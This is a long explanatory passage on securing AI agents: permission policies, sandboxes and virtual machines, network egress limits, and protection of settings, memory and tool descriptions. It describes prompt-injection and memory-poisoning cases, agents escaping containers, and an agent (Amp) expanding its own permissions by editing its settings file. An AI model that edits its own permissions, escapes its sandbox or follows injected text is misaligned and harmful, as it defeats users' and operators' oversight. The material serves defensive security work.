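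Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents remained about as useful as before on both. However, these tests automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. They therefore show that GPT-4o wrote fairly good policies, but provide little evidence about the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. Without any updates, the initial policy reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was safer than accepting them all, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion.

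*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver prevents this only if whoever sees the request refuses it. Only 6% of updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a reviewer would have few to read, but they may be hard to judge because a real to-do list and an attacker's text both reach the agent through its tools. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests.

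### Authorising a task instead of a tool

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no list of scopes can be precise enough for agents. For example, a user might say "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". OAuth can permit the agent to make transfers, but nobody can put the amount into a scope in advance, because it depends on a balance the agent has not looked up yet.

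Their system, PAuth, sends the user's request to each service involved. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary code derives from that program the exact call that Chase should expect:

```
transfer(from=user, to=Citi, amount=citi_balance(user) / 4)
```

Citi signs the balance it reports, so Chase can verify where the number came from. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It refuses a payment of $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user explicitly approves it. The services don't need to trust the agent, since each one checks the calls independently.

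Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. All 100 tasks ran without further approval when they were fully specified, but only 71 did in their original wording, because the others left out a detail or referred to something like a file of instructions.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent fill in such details before submitting a task. This would reduce the number of prompts, but the agent could also copy an attacker's text from the file into the task that the user authorises. The main protection would then be the user's review, and PAuth assumes that users review every task carefully before they submit it.

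### Turning an ordinary request into a policy

Progent and PAuth both rely on a language model to turn a request into rules, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. For example, a request to "invite the suitable candidates" leaves unclear whether the agent may look at the interviewers' calendars. A company rule against sharing "sensitive" data does not define the word in a way that a reference monitor can apply.

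A model that writes the policy also becomes part of the trusted computing base. The reference monitor enforces whatever rules it receives, so if the model writes an overly broad rule, a harmful action will pass every check. Sharma and colleagues accept this and list the service's language model among the components that PAuth trusts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that the trusted computing base then becomes probabilistic, and that there is no specification against which to prove the model correct.

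Using a model this way is still safer than asking it to approve each call. It can write the first policy before it receives any untrusted text, and a person or a program can inspect the policy before the agent starts. Sharma and colleagues also argue that most mistakes would be harmless, because PAuth blocks anything the rules do not explicitly allow. A wrong account number in a rule, for example, would usually just block the real payment. The argument is weaker for conditions the model leaves out. If a user asks for the cheapest item under $80 and the translation omits the price limit, the service could authorise a purchase over $80.

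A program can verify a policy if it has something to compare the policy with. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, describe a system that first builds such a target. It writes policies in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon. A model splits a document of requirements into single conditions, and a reviewer approves each one. Ordinary code then combines the conditions into a set L of requests that the policy must allow and a larger or equal set U that it must stay within. A model writes a policy P, and a solver checks that

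L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U

If the check fails, the solver usually returns a specific request that P handles wrongly, and the model tries again. In one example, a musician shares an album with her band and producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

The solver cannot check whether the target is right. If the conditions require only that someone be a "band member", without specifying the band, then members of any band can download the album and every check passes. Vatsa and colleagues tested their system on 200 cases for which they had a correct policy. It matched the correct policy in 178 of them, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. Another 19 policies passed all their checks but were wrong because their targets were wrong. In 17 of the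 19, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct one denied. These errors gave away too much access, whereas Sharma and colleagues expect PAuth's errors to be harmless. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, who might catch more errors.

Policies can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who work at the company Sondera, used a model to generate Cedar rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the written policy's 88 rules by hand, and the generated rules covered more of the policy. When tested on recordings of the agent doing ordinary tasks, these rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

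Mondl and colleagues present this as better coverage, but they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a policy that refused every change would have scored at least as well. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done so and continued, but a recording cannot show this. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn the protection off if policies are too narrow.

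For a full guarantee, the request and the policy would have to agree on every decision that could arise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. It says researchers would instead need agreed definitions of the agent's possible actions and of words such as "sensitive", and would have to restrict the form of requests or policies enough to compare them reliably. They would also need a method of translating requests into policies that has a known limit on how far the policy can depart from the request, and that still works when the task changes partway through.

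AutoCedar's approach seems better suited to an organisation's standing rules than to individual requests. The requirements for one conference-management system led to 79 separate checks, and someone who wants an email sent now will not review dozens of them first. Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that model-generated rules cannot override. The recruiting company could forbid any access to payroll and let a model write narrower rules for each request. A bad generated rule might then let the agent send an invitation to the wrong applicant, but not open the payroll file.

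## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

Permission rules such as Progent's apply to the tool calls an agent makes, but one call can start a program that does many other things. Suppose the recruiting agent writes a script that converts CVs to plain text, then asks to run it. A rule can allow or refuse the command that starts the script, but the running script can open files and network connections without another tool call, so the rule never applies to them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, gives this as the reason to enforce limits in the operating system, where they cover every process an agent starts.

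### The system call as a checkpoint

A program can do calculations on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, for anything else. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Opening a file takes one system call, and connecting to another computer takes several. A sandbox that checks system calls can therefore control everything a program does to the world outside it.

*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes an early sandbox called Janus, in which a program outside the kernel decided which system calls to allow. Janus had to keep its own record of which files an application had open and which folder it was working in, and that record could be wrong. What Janus had checked could also change before the call ran. Newer sandboxes put the check in the kernel, which already has the file and folder information.

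Linux offers several mechanisms that sandboxes combine:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of the files, the other processes or the network.
- seccomp filters system calls by type and by simple numerical arguments. It cannot check a file's name, because the call contains only the memory address where the name is stored.
- Landlock limits which folders a process may read or write and which network ports it may connect to.

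A small tool called bubblewrap builds sandboxes out of namespaces. The Mac equivalent, Seatbelt, checks a program's requests against a list of rules in the kernel.

Some decisions depend on what a program does while it runs, such as which address it tries to reach. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) leaves fixed rules to the kernel and sends these decisions to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. This avoids one of Janus's weaknesses, which was that a program could swap in a different address after the check.

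### Following a file write and a network request

Anthropic's documentation describes an optional sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code. Suppose a developer turns it on in Linux, and the agent runs a test script that tries to save a file in the developer's home folder.

1. Claude Code checks the command against its permission rules. In one mode it then runs most sandboxed commands without asking the developer.
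2. bubblewrap starts the script with a view of the file system in which it can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but almost nowhere else.
3. The script makes a system call to open the new file for writing.
4. The kernel finds that the home folder is read-only in this view and returns an error, so the script writes nothing.
5. Claude Code adds the error to the context window, and the model decides what to do next.

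Suppose the script tries to send data to a website. It runs in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside, so it can only reach the website through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the script.

1. The script asks the proxy to connect to the website. Claude Code has already set the standard variables that tell programs to use the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the website's name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
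3. Under the strict setting, the proxy refuses and the script receives an error. Otherwise the result depends on the permission mode. The developer may get a prompt or a classifier may decide, but in the mode that bypasses permissions the connection goes ahead.

A script that ignores the proxy variables fails sooner, because the kernel returns a "network unreachable" error. The limit therefore applies whether or not a script uses the proxy settings. But most database clients, and other tools that cannot use a proxy, fail even when the developer has approved the destination.

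The kernel blocks forbidden file writes and the proxy blocks forbidden connections, so both are in the trusted computing base. Claude Code is in it too, because it determines which commands run in the sandbox. The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local programs that give the agent extra tools run with the developer's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids this. The model can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

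These exceptions keep incompatible tools working, but they prevent complete mediation. An administrator can require the sandbox and turn off the reruns. Isolating the other tools as well requires running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs, but it uses the kernel of the host, the computer it runs on. A flaw in that kernel therefore affects every container on the machine. gVisor, which Google developed, puts a user-space kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the host.

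A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among virtual machines and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A micro virtual machine has only a few such devices, which makes it quicker to start and leaves less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that uses Firecracker to give each job its own micro virtual machine. It uses Firecracker partly because the host can control exactly which communication channels are offered.

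The overheads in the table below come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock, their own process sandbox. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which promotes a competing product, gives the start-up times for Docker, gVisor and Firecracker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor's effect on file reading in one deployment. The entry for full virtual machines is a general finding from *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021).

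| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | What must work correctly | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | The kernel, and any files the rules expose | The host kernel, the rules and the supervisor | About 5 ms per start |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host kernel, the container software and its settings | 0.57 s to start |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through a restricted set of calls | gVisor and the host kernel | 0.68 s to start; file reads 20–40% slower |
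| Micro virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware, and a few imitated devices | The hypervisor, the host kernel and the processor | 2.4 s to start |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware, and more imitated devices | The same, with more device code | Slower networking and memory |

Start-up times depend heavily on what the tester counts. According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), Firecracker's developers claim it boots in 125 milliseconds. Another figure, 2.4 seconds, covers the start of a complete container inside the virtual machine.

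A slow start matters more the more often it happens. Wang and Zheng point out that one coding task may run dozens of short commands a minute, and a delay before each would be noticeable. A virtual machine that lasts the whole session starts only once. Smaller delays are negligible next to the model's response time. In the *Caging the Agents* deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

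Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host's kernel five products use. They ran the same data-processing job in each one on a single server. The container product made 62 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 41 and the Firecracker product made 13. The lowest count was 8, for arrakis, a micro virtual machine product.

A second measure gave a different order. Of 14 kernel features that past attacks have relied on, sandboxed code could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in the Firecracker product, 11 in the container and 12 in arrakis, the most of any product. An attacker who can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. Still, the results suggest that choosing a virtual machine over a container doesn't determine how exposed the host is, because products of the same kind differ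 so much.

Isolation can also fail when an agent tries to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that the most capable models could reliably escape weakly configured containers. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent skilled in cyberattacks.

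Stronger isolation often makes ordinary work harder. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 usability tests. Two, including the researchers' own, passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

### Denying network access by default

Under default-deny egress, nothing leaves the sandbox unless a rule allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that this must be combined with file limits, because an agent without them can alter the system around it to gain network access. Without network limits, an agent that reads a secret key can send it to a stranger.

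A rule can name a numerical address, a domain, or a particular kind of request to a particular page. Wang and Zheng argue that addresses alone are too coarse, and the leak from Claude Cowork shows that domains can also be too coarse. But most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request to check more than its destination. It can do this only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's security certificate.

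By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the domain name that the program gives it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that code in the sandbox may be able to give a name that doesn't match the real destination and so reach hosts outside the allowlist. Domain name lookups can also carry information out, so NVIDIA recommends sending all of them to designated trusted servers.

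A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real access token and have the proxy insert the real one in requests to approved hosts. This requires the proxy to decrypt the requests. The web version of Claude Code uses a separate proxy for git, the tool developers use to share changes to code. That proxy attaches the real token only after checks such as whether the agent is sending changes only to the branch it was given. This gives the agent permission to make one kind of change in one place, which is much narrower than permission to contact the site.

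Network limits can also enforce the split between planning and reading. Wang and Zheng's system can run a task as a series of stages with different permissions, with pipes carrying data from one stage to the next. In the recruiting example, the first stage could read CVs without any network access and pass scores to a second stage, which could send invitations but not open the CVs. The kernel would enforce these limits even if a CV misled the model in the first stage. As in the map-reduce pattern, a false score could still get through. The developer also has to divide the task sensibly, since the kernel enforces whatever division it receives.

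### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic described in May 2026 how it isolates three of its products, each of which has different users and needs different files.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Boundary | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files for one session |
| Claude Code | The developer's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Can read most files; can write to the project folder |
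| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | Full virtual machine | Folders the user has chosen to share |

Code that claude.ai runs has no access to the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers separate from one another. The drawback is that this code cannot work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Claude Code would be much less useful with such a restriction, because developers want it to work on the projects on their machines. Anthropic at first relied on the judgement of the developers, who can usually read a shell command and tell whether it is dangerous.

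Anthropic did not expect office workers to understand commands, so the boundary around Cowork doesn't depend on that. Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the shared folders. A user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions, and a company's administrators can limit which folders employees share. Because a shortcut in a shared folder can point somewhere else, the software must find out where it leads before checking whether the path is allowed. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still hold if the agent took full control of the system inside the virtual machine.

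Anthropic reports that the standard components, including gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, have been dependable across its products. The failures were in software it had written itself, such as the proxy involved in the Cowork leak. This is one company's experience, but a plausible reason for it is that attackers and researchers have tested the standard components for much longer.

### Approving actions one at a time

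Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts increased, which it calls approval fatigue. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Adding the sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure doesn't show how many harmful requests users caught, or whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully. The security benefit comes from the sandbox's limits, which apply whether or not users are paying attention.

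Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Another option is to have a model approve actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Roughly one overreaching action in six still gets through, so Anthropic describes the classifier as an extra layer within a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues against relying on sandboxes alone because they need a lot of maintenance. Somebody has to configure each new capability the agent needs.

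### Where the agent loop runs

The code an agent writes can run in a virtual machine while the agent loop runs elsewhere. In the first version of Cowork, both ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it had the authority to grant an exception. Claude Code has such a component, which decides whether each command runs in the sandbox. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user might get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

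In Cowork's first design, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left the code in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. Local programs that supply extra tools also moved to the host, where Anthropic treats them like any other software the user installs.

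Moving the agent's loop out of the virtual machine protects the control plane in one way and exposes it in another. When the loop is inside, code that takes over the virtual machine can also tamper with the loop, for example by changing what the model is told. Moving the loop to the host protects it from that code, but the loop still handles text that comes back from the virtual machine. If that text misleads the model into calling a tool that runs on the host, the virtual machine doesn't limit what the tool can do, although it still contains the code the agent runs inside it.

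A loop outside the sandbox can run with little authority. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the loop, the credentials and the agent's code in one container, so an injection only had to get Claude to read the credentials. Anthropic moved the loop out and put the credentials for custom tools in a separate vault. When the model calls one of these tools, a proxy fetches the credential and contacts the outside service, so neither the loop nor the sandbox receives the credential.

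This separation also made the service faster. A session used to wait for its container before the model could begin, but now a container starts only if the session needs one. The median wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%.

### A second virtual machine for the supervisor

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed for cases where an agent has already taken over its sandbox and the operating system around it. The paper cites recent cases of agents bypassing their isolation, including at OpenAI. A supervisor in the same virtual machine as the agent would also be compromised, and one on the host would depend on the host staying secure. Airlock therefore puts the supervisor in a separate virtual machine, together with the policies, credentials and logs.

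Processor features keep each virtual machine's memory private from the other and from the host. The agent's virtual machine has no usable disk or network connection, only a file service and a message channel. The supervisor's machine runs both, so every file access and network request must pass the supervisor's checks. Even if the agent took over its operating system, it would have no other way out.

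This design removes the host's operating system from the trusted computing base for these checks, although the host can still delay the agent or stop it. The processor, its built-in software and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine must still work correctly. Abdollahi and colleagues report that their prototype lost less than 15% of file-system performance and between 51% and 70% of network throughput, which they consider acceptable for typical agent tasks. They measured this on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. Airlock does not prevent misuse of services the policy allows, or close every covert channel.

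### What security software cannot see

Many companies monitor employees' computers with endpoint detection software, which watches running programs for signs of an attack. This software cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the boundary that contains Claude also keeps the software out. The virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

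Recording operations at the boundary restores some visibility into what the agent did. Airlock's supervisor logs each file and network operation when handling it, and the agent cannot alter the log. An investigator could see that the agent had read a payroll file and then contacted a website, but not what its code did with the file in between.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents:

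- block network connections except to known, approved destinations;
- block file writes outside the agent's workspace;
- block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

The last control is necessary because some of these files can start programs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says only the user should change the files, by hand, and the agent's software should not offer an option to approve such a change. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and keeping passwords and tokens away from the agent.

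When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it broadly provides all three mandatory controls for shell commands, but by default it lets those commands read most of the computer, including files that contain credentials. If a user approves a new domain, the approval normally lasts for the rest of the session, whereas NVIDIA recommends asking every time an action would break the isolation rules. Asking every time is safer for each connection but brings back the frequent prompts that users stop reading.

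NVIDIA's answer is to divide actions into tiers. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and can carry out specific operations on an allowlist. Everything else needs the user's approval each time. A company can also ban access to its most sensitive files, and users can't override the ban, so those files stay protected even when someone approves a request without reading it.

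## Protecting the settings, memory and tool descriptions that steer an agent

A sandbox can't reliably contain an agent that can change the sandbox's settings. If an agent can edit the list of websites it may contact, it can add any site, and the proxy will allow the connection. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof therefore has to cover its rules as well as its code. More generally, separating the planes achieves little if text in the data plane can rewrite the control plane.

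### What steers an agent

Several kinds of text besides the user's request affect what an agent does. Project settings can include hooks, commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as when the user sends a prompt. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, with a written description of each. The table shows the usual arrangement, though details vary between products.

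| What steers the agent | Who can write it | When the agent reads it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings and hooks | The user, anyone who contributes to the project, and the agent unless something stops it | At start-up, and often again after an edit | Permissions, and commands that run automatically |
| Instruction files | The same people, and the agent | At the start of each session | How the model approaches every task in the project |
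| Long-term memory | The agent, using conversations and anything else it reads | At the start of a session, or when a memory matches the request | What the model believes about the user and the world |
| Skills | The skill's author | When a task calls for the skill | The model's method, and sometimes code that runs |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | When the agent connects to the server | Which tools the model calls, and with what values |
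| Messages from other agents | The other agent and, indirectly, the authors of whatever it read | On arrival | The task the agent is working on |

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, distinguishes hard controls in the settings file from instruction files and skills, which are written in ordinary language. A change to the settings takes effect whatever the model does, but a change to an instruction file works only if the model follows it.

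### Settings that took effect too early

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder in Claude Code, the program shows a prompt to confirm that they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, and those settings could define hooks, which are commands that run automatically. Claude Code treated local folders as safe to read, but a developer may have downloaded a folder to check a stranger's work.

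Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's consent before processing a project's settings. It advises other companies to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already covered start-up.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now immediately applies any rule in a shared project file that forbids an action, but waits until the developer trusts the folder before applying a rule that allows one. A project file can never switch on the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

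These measures still rely on the developer, who may accept a folder without reading its settings. Claude Code also applies most later edits to the settings without a restart, so a settings file that changes after the developer accepts the folder needs some other protection.

### Keeping the agent away from its own rules

The agent itself may make such an edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could change its own settings file, which included a list of commands it could run without asking. The design relied on only the developer changing this file, but the file was stored where the agent could write to it. Text from outside could therefore lead Amp to expand its own permissions.

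The paper recommends preventing agents from modifying such files and requiring a person's approval for any change. NVIDIA's ban on approving such changes through the agent's software seems better for settings, because carelessly approving a new rule affects everything the agent does afterwards, not just one command.

Products have started to enforce this. Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only even inside a project the agent can otherwise change, according to *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (2026). Anthropic offers a research preview that puts the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox and blocks writes to a built-in list of sensitive files. On a Mac, the sandbox checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it compiles the list at launch, so it doesn't protect files the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic recommends reviewing those files after an unattended run.

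It is difficult to block all writes to an agent's configuration because the agent's own software needs to make some of them. For instance, Claude Code saves a new rule when a developer tells it to stop asking about a command. The research preview therefore needs write access to Claude Code's configuration folders, and the developer has to block the sensitive paths within them. Anthropic warns that any path left writable could carry new rules or hooks into the next session, where they might run outside the sandbox.

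An organisation can also keep rules where the agent's session cannot override them. In Claude Code, settings that a company manages centrally take precedence over a developer's own. OpenAI uses a similar settings file to restrict its own use of Codex to two sandboxed modes. But central settings do not always replace local ones. Claude Code merges some lists from every settings source, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned in June 2026 that developers could always add to the list of commands exempt from the sandbox.

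### Untrusted text in long-term memory

Blocking all writes would defeat the purpose of long-term memory, because the agent has to record what it learns. But *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, points out that when untrusted content gets into memory, an attack on a single run becomes a lasting problem.

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 so that users would not have to repeat themselves. That September, The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported a flaw that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found in ChatGPT's Mac app. The design assumed that memories recorded the user's preferences, but the app could also store instructions from an untrusted document or website as a memory. ChatGPT reloaded that memory in later conversations and sent what the user typed to an outsider. OpenAI's fix blocked the route by which the data left, Futurism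 reported, but untrusted text could still be stored as memories.

Companies have tried to use AI assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that asked the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

A memory can harm an agent without containing an instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false statements to a benchmark that asks questions about a user's past conversations. One said that the user had 15 playlists, when the correct number was 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A content filter that had caught 83% of prompt injections in a separate test blocked none of them. The filter looks for suspicious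 text, so it can't detect a wrong number of playlists without the right number to compare it with.

As a further defence, Aegis, the memory system in this test, gave trusted sources an advantage when it ranked memories by their similarity to the question. At the original setting, this advantage could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 by being worded like the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

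Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust. An untrusted memory now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45. If nothing else differed, an untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one only if its similarity was at least about 0.54 higher (0.245/0.45) on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But in another test, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of the memories it needed for any of the 120 questions, and its accuracy fell to 4%.

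Aegis comes from Karunanidhi's own company, and the exact figures depend on how Aegis scores memories. The difficulty is more general, because a memory's origin is only a rough guide to whether it is true. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted memories retrieved instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

### Recording where a memory came from

A record of where text came from is useful only if it survives when the agent rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own thought. Louck calls this laundering. Laundering can also happen when a trusted tool repeats outside text, or when several untrusted sources appear to confirm one another. Labels like those in CaMeL and FIDES do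 not prevent it if the system discards them when the agent saves a memory.

Louck's system always determines a memory's origin by the channel it arrived through, not its wording. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text remains untrusted. Before a payment or another consequential action, the system checks whether an untrusted memory influenced the critical value, such as the account to pay. If so, the action requires either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval of that exact action.

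A model checker examined a small version of the design, with three memories and at most two sessions, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against Louck's.

These results depend on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system will label the attacker's text as trusted, which is why Louck asks for two independent confirmations. The guarantee also covers the agent's actions but not its answers, so a protected agent could still tell its user that they have 15 playlists.

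*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to track influence more precisely. It signs each memory and uses a language model to record which earlier memories influenced it. The system blocked every attack in a controlled test of the mechanism, but its guarantee holds only while the recorded influence stays above a threshold. Louck argues that rewriting the text can break the recorded link. Louck's rule doesn't need to estimate influence, but it marks more memories as untrusted, much as labels spread through a context window.

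Judging trust from the wording is even riskier. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident-sounding injection could earn a high trust score. It recommends scoring origin and content separately and using the lower score, so that well-written text from a bad source still scores low. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also relies on the platform's records of origin, even when the model writing the memory has added its own notes about the source.

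### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Keeping tool results away from the planner does not protect it from a hostile tool description. In CaMeL, for example, the privileged model reads the descriptions before it writes its plan.

When a tool runs on the user's own computer, a developer can read its code and pin the version, which means refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. A remote tool is harder to control because, as Anthropic points out, its operator can change how it behaves at any time after the user has approved it. An agent could keep a copy of the approved description and stop if the server sends a different one, but the operator could still change what the tool does without changing the description. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends trying any others with fake data first.

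Pinning also doesn't check what a tool returns. A reviewed connection to a code-sharing site can still deliver a document that a stranger wrote to mislead the agent. Claude Code and Cowork can use a small model to inspect tool results before they enter the context window. Anthropic prefers this to checking afterwards, because once a bad result has misled the agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Like any classifier, the small model will miss some attacks.

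### Why a signature does not show that text is safe

A publisher signs a tool description by using a private key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A signature therefore makes it hard to impersonate the publisher or alter the description on its way to the agent.

The signature calculation does not depend on what the text means, so a harmful description can have a valid signature. The publisher may be dishonest, a thief may have the key, or an honest publisher may have signed something without checking it. The publisher can also change the description and sign the new version, but a pin would block it until someone reviewed it. A signature on a description doesn't cover third-party text that the tool later returns.

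Signatures are still useful for enforcing a decision about whom to trust. For example, a company might allow descriptions only from publishers it has vetted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts such rules but says that a signature should never confer trust automatically, and that the reference monitor should keep checking what the agent does.

### What one agent tells another

An agent can give part of its job to a sub-agent. The recruiting agent might have a sub-agent read the CVs and return only each candidate's qualifications, so that the main agent never sees the full text. But Anthropic warns that this can make matters worse if the system trusts the sub-agent's answer more than the CVs because it came from "us". In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, text from a database became part of a trusted instruction for much the same reason.

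It is safer to trust a sub-agent's output no more than the least trusted thing it read. Louck applies this rule to tools whose inner workings the system cannot see, giving each output the lowest trust level among the tool's inputs. The drawback is that almost everything a CV-reading sub-agent returns is then untrusted. The main agent can use the answer as data, but cannot act on it freely unless the answer comes from a fixed list or somebody endorses it.

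The rule also requires the system to track every path between agents. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee, staff shared the harmful prompt in Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked it up. Louck's design does not cover memory that several agents share.

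### Software that trusts the agent's files

A sandbox limits the agent's own processes, but programs outside the sandbox may use the files the agent writes. Suppose a coding agent saves a file in the project folder, as its permissions allow. The developer's editor or another such program later opens the file and runs part of it with the developer's full permissions. The sandbox has worked as designed, but the other program was built on the assumption that files in the project reflect the developer's wishes.

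Ziv Karliner, who runs the company Pillar Security, wrote in a commentary for SC Media that his researchers had presented seven similar cases at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. In each, a coding tool's sandbox failed because of how the agent interacted with trusted software outside it. Karliner concludes that the security boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. His company has a commercial interest, but the conclusion follows from the definition of a trusted computing base. If a program can turn the agent's file into an action, the security policy depends on that program too.

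According to Anthropic, hooks and some helper programs run outside Claude Code's sandbox. NVIDIA recommends putting the entire development environment, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. More of the software that reads the agent's files then runs inside the sandbox, but the finished work eventually has to leave it.

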